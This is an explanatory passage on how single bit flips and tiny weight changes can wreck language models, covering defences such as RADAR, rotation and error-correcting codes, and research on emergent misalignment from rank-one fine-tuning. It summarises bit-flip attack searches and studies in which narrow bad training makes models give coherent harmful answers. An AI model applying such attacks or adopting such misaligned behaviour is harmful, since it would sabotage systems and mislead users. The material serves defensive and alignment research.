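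Reloading a large model is slow, especially for a device that has to download it. LM-Fix avoids a reload by storing extra data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size, which it uses to locate and recompute up to 50 damaged weights per layer. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this repair is more than 100 times faster than a full reload.

RADAR doesn't store the original values, so it sets the whole damaged group of weights to zero. *Crossfire* (2025) notes that this restores only part of the network's performance and does further damage when there are many flips. In Liu and Chen's random-flip test, a group of 512 weights received 1.2 flips on average. Each of four language models failed in all 1,000 trials with RADAR, but at most 34 times without any defence. Zeroing even one group could make the model fail if that group contained a super weight.

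### Spreading out the large activations

Detection and repair leave the model as fragile as before. Rotated Robustness, which Liu and Chen introduced in March 2026, is designed to make it less fragile without retraining. They traced fatal bit flips to weights that multiply a very large activation, so they spread that activation over many channels.

A layer with two inputs shows how this works. Let the activations be (10, 0) and the weights (0.3, 0.4), so the output is 10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.4 = 3. Now replace every pair (a, b) by

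((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

The activations become (7.07, 7.07) and the weights (0.495, −0.071). The output is 7.07 × 0.495 − 7.07 × 0.071, which is still 3. But an error of 1 in the first weight now changes the output by 7.07 instead of 10. (Strictly speaking, this step is a reflection, but it preserves lengths and angles just as a rotation does.)

For a whole layer with activations X and weights W, the rule is

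XW = (XQ)(QᵀW), where QQᵀ = I.

Q is the rotation matrix, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. The developer computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W, so the model only has to compute the rotation XQ as it runs. The two sides are exactly equal before quantisation, but rounding the new weights to eight bits introduces small differences.

Repeating the two-number step d times, with larger groups each time, spreads one activation over 2^d channels and divides its size by 2^(d/2). In an earlier example, normalisation left one channel at 64 and the other 4,095 near 0.1. Twelve steps would turn the 64 into a contribution of size 1 in every channel, so an error in a single weight would do far less harm. Liu and Chen fully mix the channels with the largest activations and mix ordinary ones less, which saves time.

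The same arithmetic suggests that rotation would protect against the loss of a super weight, although Liu and Chen tested only bit flips. In the invented example, an entry of 400 and a weight of 1.5 contributed 600 to one channel. If a rotation spread both over 8,192 positions, the same 600 would come from 8,192 products of about 0.07 each, and losing any one would hardly change the total. So whether a model has a super weight depends on how its numbers are arranged as well as on the function it computes.

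Liu and Chen compared their method with three others. FaR rewires the model to spread the function of its most important connections across others. RADAR is the checksum method, and QuaRot is a plain random rotation that other researchers developed to make quantisation easier.

| Defence | Failures in 1,000 random-flip trials, Qwen2.5-7B | Chosen flips needed to ruin each of eight models | Bits needed to recreate a known fatal error, Qwen2.5-7B | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time to write a token |
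|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 2 to 18 | 1 | | |
| FaR | 0 | at most 46 | 6 | 149–759% | 51–221% |
| RADAR | 1,000 | at most 100 | 2 | 2–5% | −1 to 131% |
| QuaRot | 0 | 40, 43 and 80 in the smallest three, over 100 in the rest | 12,341 | 14–68% | 4–15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 0 | 79 and 99 in two of the smallest three, over 100 in the rest | 6,133 | 5–14% | 0.5–10% |

The two rotation methods were the most robust. After 100 chosen bit flips, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.5% of questions from four MMLU subjects correctly with Rotated Robustness and 71.25% with QuaRot, both close to its score before the flips. For models with at least a billion weights, any rotation seems to give most of the protection, and the main advantage of Rotated Robustness, the newer method, is speed. It needs 0.1% to 0.6% more storage. The running times for FaR and RADAR are less reliable because Liu and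 Chen had to build their own GPU versions of these methods, which were first tested on other hardware.

The test with an informed attacker, in the fourth column, is narrow. Liu and Chen took one flip that ruins the undefended model and counted how many bits would have to change to recreate the same error in the defended one. A different error might need far fewer flips, and they say their count is not a lower bound. The chosen flips in the third column are a better test, because the search worked directly on the rotated weights. But this was the 2019 search, which found far fewer ruinous bits in Llama-2-7B than AttentionBreaker did, so a stronger search might also do better against rotation.

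Rotated Robustness also protects only the large weight matrices. It leaves out the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), the normalisation constants, the quantisation steps and the data that describe the rotation. This matters because the *SBFA* search could ruin the 8-bit Gemma-3-12B with one flip only when it could also change numbers such as the normalisation constants. Rotation may add little protection for models trained without massive activations.

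### Clipping, redundancy and safer number formats

Clipping caps each activation at about the largest value that the layer produces in normal use. It can stop the huge values produced by a weight of 10³⁸ from spreading through the network, but it is less effective against flips in integer weights, which can cause damage while activations stay within the normal range. In a language model, the cap must also be high enough to allow massive activations, or it will cause the same kind of collapse as removing a super weight. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) object in *SANAI* that clipping needs training data and can't recover the original weights.

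One method adds redundancy only where errors do the most harm. It measures each layer's sensitivity, then protects the highest bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers with an error-correcting code. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no more memory. In the version for language models, each group contains the top four bits of 12 weights, and the code can repair up to 12 errors per group. An attack that flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors in a group, so the code repairs all of them, however many weights the attack hits.

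Rahaman and colleagues tested SANAI against random faults and attackers. After 500 flips chosen by the 2019 search, an image classifier's accuracy was 10.1% without the code and 94.9% with it. They also restored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 37% to its original 70% after the SilentStriker attack. An attacker who knew about the code needed 23 times as many errors as on an undefended model to do the same damage.

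These results depend on errors hitting only the protected layers and leaving the check bits intact, but cosmic rays and Rowhammer can also flip bits in other layers and in the check bits. A secret key determines which weights share a group, and the guarantee that an attacker can't concentrate flips in one group holds only if the attacker doesn't know the key.

Galil and colleagues also find that protecting a small fraction of the most vulnerable sign bits makes a model much more resistant to their attack. They report that the attack gets past some earlier defences, including one form of redundancy coding, so how well such coding protects a model depends on the details of the code.

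Redundancy can take a lot of memory if it covers the whole model. The encoding in *DeepNcode* takes 50% to 125% more memory, and the same paper reports an overhead of three to four times the model's size for Aegis and another defence.

The number format can limit how much a flip changes a weight, as integer storage does. Training a network whose weights take only two values limits the change further, because a flip can only swap one value for the other. Guo and colleagues, who developed ModelShield, report that this raised the number of flips needed to ruin a small image classifier from about 28 to at least 500. But 500 is still less than 0.2% of its weights, and they argue that changing the model can only weaken an attack, whereas checking the weights prevents it. Their argument is fair for attacks on stored weights, as long as the check and the trusted copy are intact. Rotation and clipping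 still help if the check fails or an error occurs in the calculation.

### Proofs for small networks

Testing can show only that the flips tried were harmless. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a program that can prove that no flip of a certain kind changes a network's answer.

Suppose a four-bit weight is stored as −1, or 1111 in binary. Flipping one bit can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The program replaces the weight with ranges that include all the possible values and calculates the resulting range for each output. If the right answer always has the highest score, the weight is safe. If the ranges are too wide to decide, the program tries to solve an exact optimisation problem. Unless it runs out of time, it finds either a proof that the weight is safe or an example of a damaging flip.

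Such a proof holds no matter how much the attacker knows, but it covers only changes of up to four bits in one parameter, and only for a single input or a small region around it.

| Networks | Cases | Proved safe | Damaging flip found | Out of time after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 hidden neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Handwritten digits, 30 to 250 hidden neurons, one flip | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
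| Handwritten digits, about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |

The program often found a damaging flip instead of a proof. It settled all 2,160 cases with the smaller digit networks one way or the other, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean when they write that it "successfully verifies the absence" of attacks in those cases. The larger digit networks were more robust, as were networks with four-bit rather than eight-bit weights.

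The largest network checked in full has about 130,000 parameters, and an 8-billion-weight language model is some 60,000 times larger. For networks with up to 6 million parameters, only a sample of the parameters in each layer was tested, which can't rule out a fatal bit among the rest. Checking also becomes much harder if the attacker can change two parameters instead of one, because a network with 130,000 parameters has more than 8 billion pairs.

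## What these cases show about small updates made by training

Deleting a weight or flipping a bit changes only one number, while training usually adjusts a great many weights at once, each by a small amount. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further to fit a new task or style. Super weights and bit flips give a reason to doubt that a model will behave much as it did before just because its weights have barely changed.

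### The argument from extreme cases

The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some tiny changes to a model's parameters alter its behaviour greatly.
2. Fine-tuning often makes changes that are tiny by some measure.
3. So the size of an update does not, by itself, limit how much the update can change behaviour.

The argument should leave out flips of a top exponent bit, because they move a model an enormous distance and so are not evidence about updates that keep it close to where it started. The first premise still holds without them, because removing a super weight and the damaging flips in 8-bit weights are small both in the number of weights changed and in the distance they move the model.

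The second premise depends on the words "by some measure". A rank-one low-rank adapter (LoRA), the smallest ordinary kind, trains one column and one row of numbers and adds their product to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, 8,192 trained numbers change 16.8 million weights. This update is tiny if we count trained numbers and large if we count changed weights, and the total distance it moves the weights could be small or large. Removing a super weight changes only one weight, so both changes can be called small without being alike.

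The conclusion still follows because it is so limited. Suppose someone proposes a rule that sets an upper limit on the harm an update of a given distance can do. In the earlier invented example, removing a weight of size 1.9 moved a model by 0.12% of its norm. If that weight is a super weight, the rule must allow for total collapse at that distance, so it can't rule out collapse for fine-tuning that moved the model as far or further. This doesn't mean harm is likely. The likelihood depends on which changes training tends to make.

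### Where the local approximation holds

For a sufficiently small change, a standard formula gives the effect on the loss L, the error that training tries to reduce. Let δ be the list of changes to all the weights. Then

ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how quickly g changes. The effect of δ depends on g and H as well as on the size of δ, so two changes of the same size can have very different effects.

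In an invented case with one weight w and one input x, the output is y = wx and the loss is ½(y − t)². If the output starts at the right value t, the slope of the loss with respect to w is zero and the curvature is x².

| Input | Change in the weight | Change in the output | Increase in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a weight's input is 1,000 times larger, the same change to the weight moves the output 1,000 times further and raises the loss a million times as much. This is the case for weights that multiply a massive activation.

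Subramanian and colleagues made the same argument for super weights and tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In most layers, the activations at the positions they examined averaged 5 to 10 times the typical size, so the curvature there should have been 25 to 100 times that of a random weight. But the measured ratio averaged 2.48 and its median was 0.86, so in at least half of the comparisons the candidate super weight had less curvature than the random one. They attribute the shortfall partly to noisy measurements. The largest ratio was 74.5, which suggests that a few of the candidates are much more sensitive than random weights, though most apparently aren't.

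The formula also fails for large jumps. In the earlier normalisation example, a super weight put a value of 600 into one channel, which shrank the values in the other channels from 1 to 0.106. The table shows the same kind of approximation for one of those shrunken values, using the slope and curvature at 600.

| Change to the super weight | Large channel | Ordinary value, approximated | Ordinary value, exact |
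|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Reduced by 1% | 594 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Halved | 300 | 0.184 | 0.209 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The approximation is excellent for a 1% change, but it predicts less than a quarter of the real effect of removing the weight, because the slope and curvature at 600 don't reflect how steeply the value rises near zero. Someone who tested the model only with small changes could therefore conclude that this weight was safe to delete.

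Fine-tuning usually takes many small steps, each with a new gradient. Even if the formula describes every step well, applying it only once, at the start, may give the wrong total.

### Rare among random changes

Damaging changes may be so rare that training would hardly ever find one. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence that random changes are rarely damaging. They added random noise with a typical size of 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B and found, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of such random directions leave the model's score on a safety test intact. But when they searched for the most harmful direction, moving a short way along it destroyed every ability they tested. The same happened in a Llama model and a Mistral model.

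Random tests will almost never reveal such a direction. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so a random step in weight space typically has only 1/87,000 of its length along any given direction.

Training doesn't move a model in random directions, though, so the rarity of harmful directions is less reassuring than it seems. Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B by moving the original model along the direction each one had taken. The direction from further training by Qwen's own developers behaved much like a random one. The direction from one pass through a general set of instructions led out of the safe region sooner. The safety score collapsed quickly along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful examples, while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. So whether training moves a model in a harmful direction depends heavily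 on the data.

They also prove a limit that depends on distance, which seems to contradict the conclusion of the argument. It applies to a model that adds fresh random noise to its weights each time it runs. If such a model scores p on a test before fine-tuning, then after a move of distance d it scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where σ is the typical size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the safety test on Qwen2.5-7B, p is at least 0.9 and σ is 0.003. The formula then guarantees a score above 0.5 only for distances below about 0.0038.

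The noise moves the model by about 0.003 × √7,600,000,000 ≈ 262, nearly 70,000 times the distance the guarantee allows. Even changing every weight by one millionth would move the model by 0.087, more than 20 times that distance. A limit based only on the size of an update is possible, but it has to hold for the worst direction, so very few real fine-tuning runs would stay within it.

Changes that improve a model may be much more common. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of random changes that improved a given task grew with model size. A change that helped with one task often hurt others, so they describe large models as surrounded by specialist versions of themselves.

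Later work makes these specialists look less impressive. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on GSM8K with 300 random changes per model, then tested the best 20 from each model on new questions. Only 12 of the 18 models had any change that still helped, and on average about four of the 20 did. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added random numbers to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. On most reasoning tasks this worked as well as changing the weights, or better. They also analysed the first term of the approximation, g·δ, and found that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the output scores. The noise probably tips the model between answers it was already close to giving, rather than adding a new skill.

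### Training only the selected weights

Fine-tuning may also be unable to make a change as drastic as removing a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues trained on 2,251 science questions three times over, in batches of 16, which takes about 420 steps. Their optimiser, AdamW, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate was 0.0001. As a rough estimate, any one weight could therefore move by about 0.04 in total. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83, so the training could not have zeroed them, let alone changed a weight as much as an exponent flip can.

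It ruined the model anyway. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, where guessing scores about 25%.

| What they trained | Numbers trained | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Selected weights | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Selected weights | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Selected weights | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Selected weights and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
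| Random weights in down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
| Low-rank adapter on down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% | not tested |
| Low-rank adapter on attention | 2.1 million | 66.88% | 77.3% |

The selected weights changed by 8% of their value on average, and by 31% at most. Error on the training questions fell, but perplexity on other text rose sharply. Gradient training can therefore wreck a model through modest changes to as few as 100 weights, without removing a super weight.

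It is less clear that super weights are the cause. Subramanian and colleagues say in one passage that they ranked weights by size, and in another that they used positions identified from activation spikes. Yu and colleagues listed only two super weights for OLMo-1B, and the later search for spikes found 58 positions in all. Neither list contains even 100 super weights, let alone 8,192. Most of the trained weights were probably just large ones, and the same team had shown that zeroing large weights can be harmless.

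The random weights are the most informative comparison because they show that training a few thousand scattered weights can work. But the result comes from a single run on the smaller model. A gap of 38 percentage points is far too big to be due to chance in which questions were used, though a few more runs would show how much the result depends on which random weights were trained.

The learning rate may explain part of the collapse. All the methods used the same one, and AdamW gives every weight steps of roughly similar size. In the invented example, the weight with an input of 1,000 would need steps 1,000 times smaller to change the output as much as a weight with an input of 1. The selected weights might have trained well with smaller steps. If so, the experiment shows that they are easy to overshoot, but not that training them can't work.

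The adapters' success is also less consistent than the table suggests. In a separate test with ten random seeds, the adapter on attention averaged 62.90% in OLMo-1B and 66.05% in OLMo-7B, the latter about seven points below the untrained model. Adapters avoided collapse in both models, but these averages show an improvement only in OLMo-1B. Even there, the average is slightly below the single run that trained randomly chosen weights, so there is little evidence that adapters work better than training weights chosen at random.

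Subramanian and colleagues also report that direct training changed the selected weights 55 times as much as the adapter did, and they infer that the size of an update doesn't determine the outcome. The comparison can't support this inference, because the adapter didn't change the selected weights in the down-projections, and its figure comes from the matching rows and columns of the attention matrices. Also, if the method that made larger changes did more harm, that would if anything suggest that size matters.

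### Thirteen trained numbers

A much smaller update can work very well. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their method changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions W stretches most and by how much. Each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and many weight matrices share them. Changing one of these numbers therefore changes a group of weight matrices in a fixed pattern, and 13 numbers change almost every weight in the network's layers.

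The model reached 91% on GSM8K, but the paper reports two different scores for it before training. The score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table, where it rises to 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. In that table, 76% is the score of a smaller model. The gain could therefore be 15 points or fewer than four.

The harder tests give a better idea of the effect. Over six sets of mathematics problems, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trained. That is about two-thirds of the full improvement. (The figures for no training and full training come from an earlier study, so the comparison is not exact.)

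These results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training favours those with the right final answer. When the same 13 numbers were trained on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution makes the model learn many irrelevant details of wording, while a reward contains very little information apart from whether the answer was right.

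A 26-byte update is too small to store much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. The one-bit backdoors similarly relied on what the network had already learned. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well.

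Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the 13-number method succeeded where theirs failed because it changes all the weights of a matrix together, whereas theirs changes a few weights while their neighbours stay fixed. Such coordination may well help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because training the 4,096 random weights raised accuracy without it. The two studies also differ in their models, type of training and learning rates. Morris and colleagues tried seven rates for each update size and kept the best.

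An ordinary rank-one adapter is far larger. Morris and colleagues note that it has at least 3 million trained numbers in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. That is still less than 0.1% of the model's size. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used a rank-one adapter on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and recovered 73 to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank one was also enough for the safety training of a 14-billion-weight model.

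### From collapse to coherent misbehaviour

The super-weight experiments can't show that a small update could make a capable model misbehave while it remains fluent, because the altered models print gibberish rather than pursue a bad aim or give persuasive bad advice. This is the most serious objection to using the experiments as a warning about training, and answering it requires a different kind of evidence.

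The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) report that Turner and colleagues produced this effect in 2025 with a rank-one adapter. Rao's team repeated it by training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on bad financial advice with a single such adapter. They counted an answer as misaligned only if another model judged it both harmful and coherent.

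Rao and colleagues found the effect fragile in other ways. At first, training on 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against another round of training on bad answers. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also looked for the abrupt change in the adapter that Turner and colleagues had reported at the onset of misalignment, but found no change that reliably matched the model's behaviour.

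In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied the rank directly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code.

| Update | Coherent misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | about 0.3% |

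Here the update with the fewest trained parameters had the broadest bad effect. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training strengthens a general tendency the model already has, while an adapter with more capacity can learn the skill separately.

Smaller updates are not always worse. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no such peak at low rank. Training all the weights on bad medical advice instead of insecure code produced about 22% misaligned answers, more than any adapter in the table.

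Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the distance the weights moved explained the low figure for full training, by adding a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values. The strongest penalty eliminated the insecure code, but broad misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.2% at every penalty strength. Shrinking the full update did not make it act like a low-rank one, so the structure of the update probably mattered more than its size. They ran this test with only one seed.

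### A weight the model needs and a change that steers it

Removing a super weight shows that the model depends on it, but not that adjusting it is a good way to control the model. The 13 trained numbers, by contrast, change what the model does, but the model worked before they were added, and setting them to zero restores the original model.

Adapters don't seem to develop their own super weights, either. Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 positions that a trained adapter had changed most, then trained again with those positions frozen. Accuracy in OLMo-1B was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without the restriction, so the adapter could evidently do as well by changing other positions.

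The same distinction applies to directions in a model's activations. Drake and Eberstadt looked for directions that separate misaligned answers from ordinary ones, and the directions they found were largely different for each kind of bad training. Removing the medical direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction or the insecure-code direction had no such effect, so the medical direction was partly necessary for that model's behaviour. Adding the insecure-code direction to a different model raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction, so such a direction can also steer a model, though weakly.

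Pushing a 7-billion-weight model away from the medical direction while training it on bad medical advice roughly doubled its rate of misaligned answers, from 24% to 50%. The rate rose in all three training runs. Drake and Eberstadt think the training compensated for the push by strengthening the tendency further. Even a direction that controls behaviour in a finished model can therefore be a poor guide to what further training will do.
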